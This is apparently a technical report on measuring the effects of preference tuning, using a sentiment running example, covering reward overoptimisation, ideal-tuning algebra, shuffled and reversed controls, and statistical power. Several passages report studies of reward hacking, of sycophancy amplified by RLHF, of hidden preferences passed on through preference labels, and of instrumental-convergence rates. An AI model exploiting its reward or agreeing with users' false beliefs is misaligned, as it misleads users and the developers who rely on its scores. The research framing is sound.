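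They tested the part about data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best gold reward closely followed √log M, which grows by only 40% while M grows 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. A straight line and a square root both fitted much worse.

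Aouad and colleagues use theory to derive the early rise with KL divergence, and the curves they fitted to their experiments cover only the effect of the data. They picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training language models with reinforcement learning, and a reward model again stood in for people. Gao and colleagues point out a limitation that applies to both studies. If the gold reward differs from what people want, optimisation can exploit that difference too, and neither set of curves would show it.

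An evaluator with saved checkpoints from a training run can draw similar curves for sentiment, using the reward classifier's score in place of the proxy reward and the evaluation classifier's score in place of the gold reward. If the evaluation classifier's score flattens or falls while the reward classifier's score keeps rising, an earlier checkpoint is probably better. If the two classifiers share many errors, the curves will separate too late or not at all. Choosing a checkpoint this way also makes the evaluation classifier less independent, because errors that happen to raise a checkpoint's score now influence which one is chosen. The final comparison should therefore use new prompts and preferably another scorer or human raters.

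### What to report beside the sentiment score

Four additional measures cover most of the failures described here. Each should compare the tuned model with the reference model on the same prompts.

| Measure | Failure it catches | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency: perplexity under a separate language model | Gibberish with a high sentiment score | Fluent stock phrases |
| Diversity: share of different word pairs across all outputs | The same praise after every prompt | Varied nonsense |
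| Fit to the prompt: ratings of whether the text follows from it | A hotel review inside a fantasy novel | A narrower range of subjects |
| Human reading of a random sample | Errors that the classifiers share | Habits that labellers like, and rare failures |

A large rise in perplexity suggests broken text, but a large fall can also be a warning, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Diversity has to be measured across the outputs for all prompts together, because 400 continuations can all end with the same recommendation without any one of them repeating itself. The two sets of outputs being compared should also have the same total length, since the share of different word pairs falls as a collection grows.

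Fit to the prompt is the hardest of the four to automate. The teaching model that continued "I would not recommend this movie because" with praise wrote fluent, positive text, and its outputs could have been quite varied. A rater asked whether the second half follows from the first sees the contradiction immediately. This question should be separate from the one about sentiment. Otherwise each rater has to decide how much coherence to give up for a more positive text, and raters will decide differently.

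Ziegler and colleagues suggest another way to get more consistent answers from human readers, which is to ask them to describe or correct what is wrong with a text instead of rating it. Two readers may disagree about which fault is worst, but each can usually accept that the other has found a real one.

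## How is the effect of tuning separated from the base model's habits?

A model that writes positive reviews 90% of the time after tuning may have done so before, or the evaluator may have picked openings that almost any model would continue with praise. Subtracting the reference model's score from the tuned model's score mostly corrects for this, but the size of the shift still depends on how the reference model already scored on those prompts.

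### What ideal tuning does to a model

The formula for the best possible tuned model follows from the training objective in a few steps. For one prompt x, training tries to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

over the model's own outputs y. Since r equals β times the logarithm of e^(r/β), the two terms combine into

−β log[π(y|x) / (ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β))].

The product ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) is not yet a probability, because its values over all texts do not add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z(x), fixes that:

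π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The average that training is meant to maximize is now β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*, which is also the optimum for DPO.

Ideal tuning multiplies the old probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If two texts have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities therefore stays the same.

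The simplest case is a yes-or-no reward, which is 1 for a positive text and 0 for any other. If the reference model continues a prompt positively with probability p, the ideal tuned model does so with probability p′, where

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

The log-odds of a positive output therefore rise by 1/β on every prompt. (These log-odds describe how often the model writes something positive, not how confident a classifier is about one text.) An equal rise in log-odds can mean very different gains in percentage points:

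| Positive before tuning | After, 1/β = 1 | After, 1/β = 2 | After, 1/β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 74% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

With 1/β = 1, a prompt at 50% gains 23 points and one at 95% gains only 3, so the choice of prompts can determine the result. Suppose one evaluator uses prompts that all start at 50%, and another uses a set in which half start at 5% and half at 95%. Both measure an average of 50% before tuning. After the same tuning, the first measures a shift of 23 points and the second a shift of 5.

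With stronger tuning, the prompts that gain the most are those with lower starting shares. With 1/β = 4, prompts that start at 5% gain 69 points and those that start at 50% gain 48. The gain is largest at a starting share of 1/(1 + e^(1/(2β))), which is 38% for 1/β = 1 and 12% for 1/β = 4.

The small gain at 95% is a ceiling effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more general version. For any yes-or-no property of a text, the shift under ideal tuning contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the reference model produces that property. The shift is therefore close to zero when the reference model almost always or almost never produces it. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the same algebra applies to positive sentiment.

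Ceiling effects also distort comparisons between tuned models that started from different reference models. In the running example, tuning raised the share of positive outputs from 52% to 71%, a rise of 0.82 in log-odds. The same rise in log-odds would take a reference model from 90% to only 95%. A developer who saw gains of 19 and 5 points might wrongly conclude that the second tuning had failed.

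Reporting log-odds helps, but evaluators should calculate them for each prompt rather than from the overall share. In the set with half its prompts at 5% and half at 95%, the overall share rises from 50% to 55%, an increase of only 0.2 in log-odds, even though the log-odds on every prompt rise by 1. Estimating a rate for each prompt takes many completions, and a prompt whose completions are all positive has no finite log-odds. Prompts on which the reference model is positive roughly 20% to 80% of the time are the most convenient, as long as the report describes how the evaluator chose them.

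### Predicting the shift from untuned outputs

Tuning follows the reward, but an independent classifier scores the result. Let g be the evaluation classifier's score. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for one prompt, ideal tuning shifts the average of g by exactly

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the reference model's outputs. When tuning is light, so that 1/β is small, this is close to

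(1/β) · Cov(g, r).

Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of tuning, which this report writes as 1/β. The covariance is the average of the product of the reward and the evaluation classifier's score, minus the product of their averages. It is positive if texts with a high reward also tend to get high scores from the classifier.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two yes-or-no classifiers label the reference model's outputs for one prompt as follows:

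| | Evaluation classifier: positive | Evaluation classifier: not positive |
|---|---|---|
| Reward classifier: positive | 40% | 10% |
| Reward classifier: not positive | 12% | 38% |

The covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.52 = 0.14. With 1/β = 0.2, the approximation predicts a shift of 2.8 points on the evaluation classifier, which agrees with the exact formula. With 1/β = 1, it predicts 14 points and the exact shift is 13. With 1/β = 3, it predicts 42 points, but the exact shift is only 25. The evaluation classifier labels only 80% of the rewarded texts positive, so tuning cannot raise the share it labels positive above 80%. This limits the shift on this prompt to 28 points.

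The evaluator has to compute the covariance across outputs for the same prompt, then average it over prompts. Pooling all the outputs first can be badly misleading, since two classifiers may agree closely only because some prompts are cheerful and others gloomy. Tuning cannot change the prompts, so that agreement contributes nothing to the shift.

Errors that the two classifiers share raise the covariance just as correct judgements do, so a positive covariance doesn't prove that the reward tracks sentiment. The covariance also predicts only the direction of the shift under light tuning. Shapira and colleagues point out that as tuning gets stronger, a few texts with extremely high rewards can dominate e^(r/β) and reverse the shift. In the earlier example with odd, overrated strings, the covariance between reward and true positivity is about 1.2, which correctly predicts the rise under light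 tuning but not the collapse at β = 0.5.

An evaluator can estimate how tuning would shift the evaluation scores without tuning the model. The evaluator samples many completions of each prompt from the reference model, scores them with both classifiers, and weights each completion by e^(r/β). The predicted shift is the weighted average of the evaluation scores minus their plain average. Ziegler and colleagues used the same reweighting to estimate the highest reward that their small models could reach.

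The evaluator can compare the measured shift with the predicted one. If the measured shift is much smaller, training probably stopped short of the optimum. A much larger shift suggests that something besides the reward raised the score, such as different sampling settings or the texts used in training.

Sampling works only while the tuned model stays fairly close to the reference model. As the KL divergence grows, the most important texts become too rare to appear in the sample, and the few high-reward texts that do appear carry nearly all the weight. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, n weighted samples are equivalent to about n · e^(−2·KL) unweighted ones. A thousand completions are then equivalent to about 135 at 1 nat, 18 at 2 nats, and less than one at 4 nats. Ziegler and colleagues found the estimate impractical at larger divergences, and they let the models they trained on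 human sentiment labels move 10 nats from the reference model. The problem is smaller with a yes-or-no reward because the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference model's completion earns the reward. For a prompt with p = 5%, the limit is about 3 nats.

### Choosing the starting point

Such predictions describe an ideal. To find out what caused a real shift, the evaluator needs comparisons that each remove one possible cause. The next table adds some of these comparisons to the running example, again with invented figures.

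| Source of the outputs | Share positive |
|---|---|
| Raw base model | 44% |
| Reference model | 52% |
| Model tuned with shuffled preferences | 56% |
| Model tuned with reversed preferences | 35% |
| Reference model with a positive instruction | 67% |
| Better of two reference outputs | 66% |
| Tuned model | 71% |

The raw base model and the tuned model differ by 27 points, and 8 of those come from the reference model's earlier training. Using the reference model as the baseline excludes those 8 points.

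In real models, training before preference tuning can account for nearly all of the difference between the tuned model and the base model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested four published checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, on recalling information from the prompt. The base model failed 194 times out of 400. After supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, it failed 58 times, and after DPO 49 times. The DPO model failed 145 fewer times than the base model, but only 9 fewer times than the supervised fine-tuned model that DPO started from.

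*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a larger change at the DPO stage in an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. One class of confident errors rose from 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning to 2.79% after DPO. The rate after DPO is nearly ten times the base model's, but only 2.4 times that of the supervised fine-tuned reference model.

A model's starting point can also persist in its final score. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on eleven mixtures of the two parties' answers, producing models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each model on further mixtures. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to their starting scores, so a score of 0.9 after this stage would come from the earlier fine-tuning.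 A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought all eleven models to about 0.5.

Reweighting would produce much the same pattern. Balanced preferences give neither answer a higher reward, so they don't change the log-odds between the two. The researchers needed a clear majority of opposing answers to bring an extreme model back to the middle with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the model's answers towards the proportions in the data, wherever the model starts.

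### Comparing successive checkpoints

Developers of open models often publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, so anyone can compare the model before and after DPO. Tülu 3 is popular for this because it includes checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose comparing three checkpoints to test whether preference data can teach a model an intensely validating style, in which it affirms a distressed user's feelings at once and delays practical advice. They have not yet run the comparison. It would use 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases where a model must choose between refusing and giving emotional support. Each checkpoint would answer every prompt five times, and the fine-tuned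 checkpoint would be the baseline.

Like many sentiment checks, this plan can understate GPT-4o's total influence. GPT-4o wrote some of the example answers for the supervised stage and also rated the responses for the DPO stage. If it has a validating style, the reference model may already have learned part of it. Subtracting the reference model's score isolates what DPO added, but leaves out what the model learned from GPT-4o's example answers.

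A checkpoint comparison also cannot identify which part of a training stage caused the change, because the DPO stage introduces a new objective, new texts and new settings at once. *The Alignment Paradox* calls its sequence of checkpoints a "causal ladder", while *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* describes similar comparisons as observational. "Observational" is the right description for both, because neither sequence includes a model that went through the same stage without the preference signal.

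Even whether tuning will strengthen or weaken a habit can be hard to predict. Tülu 3 models had picked up habits from their supervised data, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked these habits through the two later training stages. Some became stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no simple rule to predict which. The habits generally did not disappear.

Leaving out a middle checkpoint can reverse the conclusion. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gave OLMo-3 checkpoints 76 tasks and counted outputs that showed instrumental convergence, meaning the pursuit of things such as power or resources because they help with almost any goal. The rate was 25% after supervised fine-tuning, 38% after DPO, 46% partway through the final reinforcement-learning stage and 12% at the end of that stage. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show a 13-point drop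 and miss the 13-point rise after DPO. With 76 tasks, the paired 95% interval for that rise runs from just above zero to 26 points, so its size is very uncertain.

### Shuffling and reversing the preferences

A shuffled control measures how much of the shift occurs without the information in the preferences. The evaluator starts from the same reference model and keeps every pair of texts, but tosses a coin to decide which text in each pair counts as preferred. Comparing the tuned model with this control separates the effect of the preferences from the effects of exposure to the texts and of training itself. In the table, the shuffled control reaches 56%, so 4 of the 19 points occur without a preference signal and the other 15 can be attributed to the preferences.

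Exposure alone could quite plausibly have an effect. In the experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, ordinary fine-tuning on positive reviews raised the classifier score from 0.489 to 0.539, compared with 0.602 for PPO.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lays out an unusually full set of controls for DPO. The paper studies models' ability to report on their own internal states, and its training conditions use the same 5,000 preference pairs. Besides standard DPO, they include:

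- DPO with shuffled preferences, which removes the information about which text is better;
- DPO with reversed preferences, which keeps the information but flips its direction;
- ordinary training on the preferred texts alone, which removes the contrast with a rejected text;
- the same training with a KL penalty, which tests whether staying close to the reference model matters;
- DPO applied directly to the base model, which removes the supervised stage.

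A sentiment check rarely needs all of these. If the developer can do only one extra training run, the shuffled control is the most useful addition, although two or three runs with different shuffles are better.

How the evaluator shuffles also matters. If preferred texts came mostly from one group of prompts, a shuffle across all the data would break that pattern along with the one under test. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) avoids this by shuffling people's moral judgements only within each category of moral concern, which preserves each category's balance of approval and disapproval. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reassigns preference weights only among responses to the same prompt. The researchers made ten such controls for each of four combinations of model and dataset. Training with the real weights increased the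 margin in favour of preferred responses more than any of the forty controls did. If the weights carried no information and the four settings were independent, the real weights would beat all ten controls in every setting only about once in 15,000 attempts.

When the developer intervened by selecting certain pairs, the right control is a random sample of pairs, not shuffling. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) trained one model with DPO on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs from a pool of 740,000, and a control model on 25,000 pairs drawn at random from the same pool. Both sets contained genuine preferences, so a difference between the two models would come from the selection.

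Tuning on reversed preferences provides a sharper test, because it should push the score below the reference model's. This is especially useful when the reference model already scores near the ceiling, where an increase may be too small to detect but a decrease may be obvious. If the reference model scores 95% on a prompt, ideal tuning with 1/β = 1 adds 3 points, while the same tuning with reversed preferences subtracts almost 8.

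Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used this design to test whether a judge can pass on a taste that the training texts never mention. A copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, the student, wrote five continuations of each of many number sequences. The researchers told a second copy, the judge, to love a certain animal. They marked the continuation whose probability rose most when the judge had those instructions as preferred, and the one whose probability rose least as rejected. They then tuned one student on these preferences and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A control student learned from a judge without the instructions. They asked each student to name a favourite animal from a list of five.

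These are the changes in preference for the target animal after DPO, on the paper's own scale:

| Target | Normal labels, against control | Swapped labels, against control | Half the difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 6.67 | −1.20 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 6.62 | +2.89 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 0.68 | −0.39 |

The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, separate two kinds of change. Half the difference between the two students estimates the effect of the labels' direction, and the average is the change from the control that they share. The direction of the labels accounts for most of the change for cats and lions, but there is hardly any effect for pandas.

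A second experiment shows why the swapped model is worth training. This time the judge chose between two continuations by answering in text. The student with normal labels gave cats, the target animal, a higher probability than the control did on 82% of questions. That result alone would suggest that the tuning worked, but the student with swapped labels exceeded the control on 100% of questions. The direction of the labels therefore did not cause the shift towards cats. One possible cause is the control, which had also learned preferences, but from a neutral judge. The normal and swapped students used exactly the same texts, so comparing them with each other is safer than comparing either with the control.

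### Subtracting a control model's rate

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, subtract the control's rate directly from the tuned model's. They used ordinary fine-tuning rather than preference tuning, but the same subtraction applies to both. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences from a model instructed to prefer pandas, and two control copies on sequences from a model without that instruction. Across 50 wordings of a question asking for a favourite animal, the first two copies gave "panda" average probabilities of 53% and 56%. The controls averaged 17%, so the net effect was 36 to 39 percentage points. The original model was also at about 17%, so training on number sequences did not by itself make "panda" more likely.

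The subtraction became more important when Masud and Shefa compressed the trained copies and the controls in the same way, storing each weight with fewer bits, because compression can change any model's answers. With one 4-bit method the trained copies rose to between 61% and 67%, and with another they fell to between 28% and 30%, while the controls stayed near 17%. The change was therefore specific to the preference the copies had learned.

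Subtracting percentages can mislead near zero, just as it can near a ceiling. At 3 bits, the controls fell to 2% and the trained copies to 13% and 8%. The net effect shrank to between 6 and 11 points, which would suggest that compression had removed most of the preference. But the gap in log-odds, calculated from these averages, was 1.7 to 1.8 before compression and 1.4 to 2.0 afterwards. Masud and Shefa also checked the gap in log-probability, and counted a preference as amplified only if it had grown on both measures. They consider the 3-bit models too degraded for a clean measurement.

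With two training runs on each side, this design gives only a rough idea of the variation between runs.

### When random rewards raise the score

If rewards come from coin tosses, every text has the same expected reward, and the reweighting formula predicts no change. In 2025, researchers who trained language models on mathematics problems found an exception. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the debate. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A before-and-after comparison with correct rewards would have attributed the whole gain to the reward, although almost three quarters of it also appeared with random rewards.

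The result depended heavily on the starting model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards did little for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or made it worse. This may partly be because Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 55% of them, compared with 4% for Llama. The same paper suggests that Qwen's initial score was too low because the prompt format did not suit it. If so, some of its apparent improvement in mathematics would have come from learning to handle the format.

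Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping, a detail of the training algorithm, may reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Another is that strong models improve for different reasons. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that on a different test, where accuracy rose only slightly, the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

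Nobody seems to have reported a comparable effect for sentiment, and DPO is a different algorithm. Even so, a shuffled or random control from one model family cannot replace a control on another, because the reference model's habits determine what training brings out. An evaluator should also check that the prompt format suits the reference model before attributing a low score to the model itself.

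### Getting the change without tuning

Two more controls do not change the reference model's weights. The first is an instruction: the evaluator can ask a chat model for a cheerful continuation. GPT-2 does not follow instructions reliably, so the evaluator might instead put a glowing sentence before the review's opening and exclude it from the text the classifier scores. In the running example, the instruction brings the reference model to 67%.

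This figure shows that the reference model could have written this positively. It does not weaken the conclusion that tuning caused the 19-point shift, since the tuned model reached 71% without an instruction. But a developer who can add an instruction to every prompt gains only 4 more points from tuning.

The second control is best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model generates n outputs for each prompt and the evaluation classifier scores the one with the highest reward. If the two classifiers agreed perfectly, the chance of a positive output would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single output is positive. With two samples, prompts at 5%, 50% and 95% would rise to 10%, 75% and 99.8%. For 400 prompts that vary as much as those in the running example seem to, the better of two outputs would be positive about 66% of the time. The tuned model does slightly better than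 that.

Selection of this kind is another form of reweighting. Shapira and colleagues prove that it shifts the average evaluation score by

n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)),

where U is the share of the reference model's outputs whose reward is no higher than that of the text in question. Unlike the formula for ideal tuning, this one describes the actual procedure exactly, because there is no training that could fall short.

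Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reference model's outputs predict the direction of a change. They took factual questions and added a user's false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. Agreement received the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they then used best-of-n sampling on a different model, agreement became more common as n grew on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less common on the others. A model tuned with PPO also agreed with users more often than its starting checkpoint did.

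Instructing the model to write both kinds of answer helped because some models rarely agree with a false belief unprompted. Answers written on instruction may differ from spontaneous ones, so the measured rewards may be slightly inaccurate, but the direction was still right on average.

### Splitting the results by prompt

An overall shift can hide opposite changes, as it would have in Shapira and colleagues' experiment without the split. For sentiment, the obvious split is by how positive the prompts are. This split rules out a few easy prompts as the source of the whole shift and reveals ceiling effects.

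The evaluator must not use the same reference outputs both to sort the prompts and to measure the shift. In the running example, the reference model's output was positive on 208 prompts. The tuned model's output was positive on 174 of those, or 84%, so tuning seems to have made the positive prompts worse by 16 points. But some of the 208 were positive only by luck, and a second output from the same reference model would be positive less often too. With plausible invented figures for that second output, the picture changes:

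| First reference output | Second reference output positive | Tuned output positive | Shift from first output | Shift from second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (208 prompts) | 73% | 84% | −16 points | +11 points |
| Not positive (192 prompts) | 29% | 57% | +57 points | +28 points |

The apparent harm was regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Using one set of reference outputs for sorting and another for measuring avoids it. So does sorting by the prompt text alone, either with a classifier or by hand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk sort by hand, fixing their four groups of prompts in advance. They would take a rise concentrated in prompts about distress as a sign of the specific style they are looking for, and an equal rise in every group as a sign of general warmth. That inference needs care because, as the figures in the table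 suggest, neutral questions may have less room for emotional language. A smaller rise there is therefore not necessarily evidence of the specific style.

### Does reweighting count as a real effect?

Ideal preference tuning only changes how likely the model is to produce texts that the reference model could already produce. Some researchers therefore doubt that tuning teaches a model anything. In support, *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that DPO models differ from their reference models mainly in the first few tokens of a response. If the same is true for sentiment, tuning may do little more than make the model begin with "I loved" and then continue as the reference model would. An evaluator could test this by giving the reference model the tuned model's first five tokens and letting it continue. If most of the sentiment shift remains, tuning mainly changed how the outputs begin.

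*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) builds on the same idea by using training with random rewards to find out what a starting model could already do. The rewards carry no information about correct answers, so any improvement must draw on abilities that the model had but did not use reliably. In one comparison, two starting models learned from the same outputs and the same random rewards, but one changed more than the other.

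The argument for calling reweighting a real effect is that a developer who wants more positive reviews cares how often the model writes them, and a rise from 5% to 74% is a large change for anyone who uses it. If shuffling the preferences doesn't change the score and reversing them lowers it, the preferences caused the rise, whether or not the model could have written the same reviews before tuning.

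Saying that tuning "only" reweights the reference model can also understate the change. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so any tuned model is a reweighting of its reference model for some choice of reward, even if it has learned a great deal. The description therefore fits shallow and deep changes alike. The amount of reweighting is more informative. At 10 nats, a typical output of the tuned model might not appear in thousands of samples from the reference model, so it is a stretch to call that output an existing habit. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas real training changes weights that all prompts share. A shift on held-out prompts means that the model applied what it learned to openings it had never seen.

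The second view is more useful for a sentiment check. The claim under test is that preference tuning made the model write positively more often, and reweighting can make that true. To claim that the model acquired a new ability, the evaluator would need stronger evidence that the reference model cannot reach a similar score with an instruction or with a modest number of samples to choose from. In the running example, the reference model can nearly reach that score with one instruction or two samples.

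## What does it mean when the score does not move?

A tuned model may score about the same as its reference model for several reasons, each with its own check. The tuning may have failed, the test may have been too small, the classifier may be insensitive to the change, or the evaluator may have run the wrong model or used the wrong settings.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong model or settings | Confirm that the tuned weights are active, and that prompt format and sampling match training |
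| Test too small | Calculate the smallest shift that the test would probably have detected |
| Insensitive classifier | Score texts that people agree differ in sentiment |
| Failed tuning | Measure token probabilities, KL divergence and the reward on held-out prompts |

It makes sense to start with the weights and settings, because that check takes minutes and a fault there makes every other measurement meaningless.

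### Weights, prompt format and sampling

Developers often tune a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. They usually save the adapter separately, so an evaluator can easily run the original model without it by mistake. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the manual for a library that manages adapters, describes two functions, get_model_status and get_layer_status, that list a model's loaded adapters and show which are active.

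An adapter can also be attached without its trained weights. By default, Hugging Face initialises a new adapter so that it has no effect on the model's outputs. If the trained weights then fail to load, the program may only print a warning about missing keys, and the "tuned" model will behave exactly like the reference model.

With any kind of tuning, the evaluator can calculate the log-probability of a few fixed texts under both models. If the results agree to the last digit, the evaluator has almost certainly run the same weights twice. Small differences are harder to interpret because, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out, log-probabilities from a model on a shared server fluctuate even between identical requests. The evaluator should therefore run a null test like Kaplan's first.

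For chat models, the chat template should also be checked. It adds markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Raschka's *why prompt templates matter* describes how a program can add the opening marker twice, once when it applies the template and again when it splits the text into tokens. The prompt looks almost the same on screen, but the model may behave differently. Comparing the token IDs from training and evaluation will reveal the extra marker.

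These markers can matter a lot. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied a fine-tuned model's stored results for earlier tokens into the model from before fine-tuning. This transferred some behaviours, such as answering in German, and the tokens of the system prompt and chat template had a disproportionate effect. An evaluator who leaves out the template may therefore leave out the tokens that the tuned behaviour depends on most. *As a Language Model* (2026) runs models with and without the template to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format, and the same comparison would work here.

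At least one run should also use the same temperature, prompt length and completion length as training. If the score moves under those settings but not under the ones planned for deployment, the tuning worked but its effect doesn't extend to the deployment settings.

### The smallest detectable shift

The smallest detectable shift is usually defined as the true shift that a test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level:

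smallest detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE.

The example with 400 prompts had a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the 95% interval excludes zero only if the observed shift is larger than 1.96 × 2.8, or about 5.5 points. The smallest detectable shift is about 8 points, because a true shift of that size produces an observed shift above 5.5 about 80% of the time. If the true shift is 3 points, this happens less than 20% of the time, so the evaluator should expect a flat result even though the tuning had an effect.

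*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that smaller effects are still detectable but "more often missed than found". Strictly, that applies only to effects below 1.96 standard errors, which is 5.5 points here. An effect of exactly that size has an even chance of being detected.

The same paper shows that the smallest detectable shift depends on how often the two models get different labels, as well as on the number of prompts. Only prompts where the labels differ indicate which model is more positive. In the paper's tests, a gain of 3.0 points between two systems that rarely disagreed was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points between two that disagreed more often. A sentiment check with one completion per prompt can't benefit much from low disagreement, because random sampling produces different labels even when the model hasn't changed. In the running example,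 two completions by the same reference model would get different labels on about 28% of prompts.

More completions reduce this noise. Miller calculates that, in an example with 198 questions, ten answers per question instead of one lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Applying his formula to the invented variances of the running example gives these figures, in points:

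| Prompts | 1 completion each | 5 completions each | 10 completions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 25 | 23 |
| 400 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

With 16 prompts, as in Hugging Face's demonstration, a check on the share of positive texts would often miss even a very large effect. A change is even harder to detect if nearly all of the reference model's texts are already positive, because the share can then rise only slightly, however well the tuning worked.

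If the developer saved several checkpoints near the end of training, averaging their scores on each prompt can also reduce noise. Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming problems. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one checkpoint from each run, which is not quite significant, and 3.5 when five consecutive checkpoints were averaged. The averaged score describes the last stretch of training, not the final checkpoint alone.

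Evaluators can calculate the smallest detectable shift before they run the test, then publish it with the results. *MedHELM* (2025), an evaluation of language models on medical tasks, reports this figure for each of its benchmarks, such as 0.008 for one and 0.087 for another. These are averages over all pairs of nine models, so the figure for a particular pair can be higher or lower.

### Testing the classifier on a known difference

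To test whether the classifier can detect a change in sentiment, the evaluator needs texts known to differ. An easy way to get them is to run the reference model twice, once with its ordinary prompts and once with an instruction to be cheerful. In the running example, the instruction raised the share of texts classified as positive from 52% to 67%, so the classifier responds to cheerful writing by this model.

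When the score does not move, a person should first read some of the texts without knowing which came from prompts with the instruction. If the person can't tell them apart, the model probably ignored the instruction, and the test shows nothing about the classifier. If the person sees a clear difference, the classifier is failing to detect it.

Passing this test is only partly reassuring, because a model told to be cheerful may write obvious praise, while the tuning may have produced a subtler change. An evaluator should therefore add a second set of texts that show the intended change. For fiction, these could be pairs of short scenes that differ only in whether the characters are content, with no opinion words in either.

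The classifier's errors also hide part of a real shift. In the running example, the true-positive rate is 0.90 and the false-positive rate is 0.15, so only 75% of a true shift appears in the scores, and the test can reliably detect only true shifts of about 11 points or more. Fiedler found a difference of 0.09 between the two rates for one judge. With that difference, a true shift of 25 points would appear as about 2 points.

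Changes in the classifier's error rates can hide a shift completely. Suppose tuning raises the true share of positive texts from 49% to 60%, but the new texts express happiness subtly. If the true-positive rate falls to 0.80 and the false-positive rate to 0.10, the classifier calls 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 52% of the tuned outputs positive, the same share as before tuning.

Even methods designed to find any difference between two models can miss a deliberate change. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods that compare outputs and describe how they differ. One test used a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this, and both reported instead that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed.

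### Did training change the model at all?

If the settings are correct, the test is large enough and the classifier is sensitive, the tuning is the most likely problem. KL divergence and the reward on held-out prompts help show where it went wrong.

A KL divergence close to zero means training hardly changed the model. The run may have been too short, the KL penalty may have been too strong, or the training data may have been altered before it reached the model. *Edge-Deployable LLM Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU for Telecom Network Troubleshooting* (2026) reports a case in which a chat template silently removed the reasoning that the model was meant to learn from the training examples. In preference tuning, if a template removed the only difference between two responses, the model could learn nothing from that pair. Developers can catch this by decoding a few tokenized training examples back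 into text and reading them.

The divergence also limits how large the shift can be. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the share of texts with any given property can change by at most

√(KL/2),

where KL is the divergence in nats per text. At 0.01 nats, the share of positive texts can't have changed by more than about 7 points, whatever classifier the evaluator uses. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the inequality is useful only for very small divergences.

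If the divergence is clearly above zero but the held-out reward is flat, the model has changed in a way that doesn't raise the reward. A reward that rose only on the training prompts suggests that the model learned those prompts without generalising. If the held-out reward rose, the optimisation worked, and either the reward doesn't track sentiment or the evaluation classifier doesn't detect the change.

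DPO has no separate reward model, but the evaluator can check whether tuning increased the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one in each held-out preference pair. If it did so for only about half of the pairs, the model has learned nothing general about the preferences.

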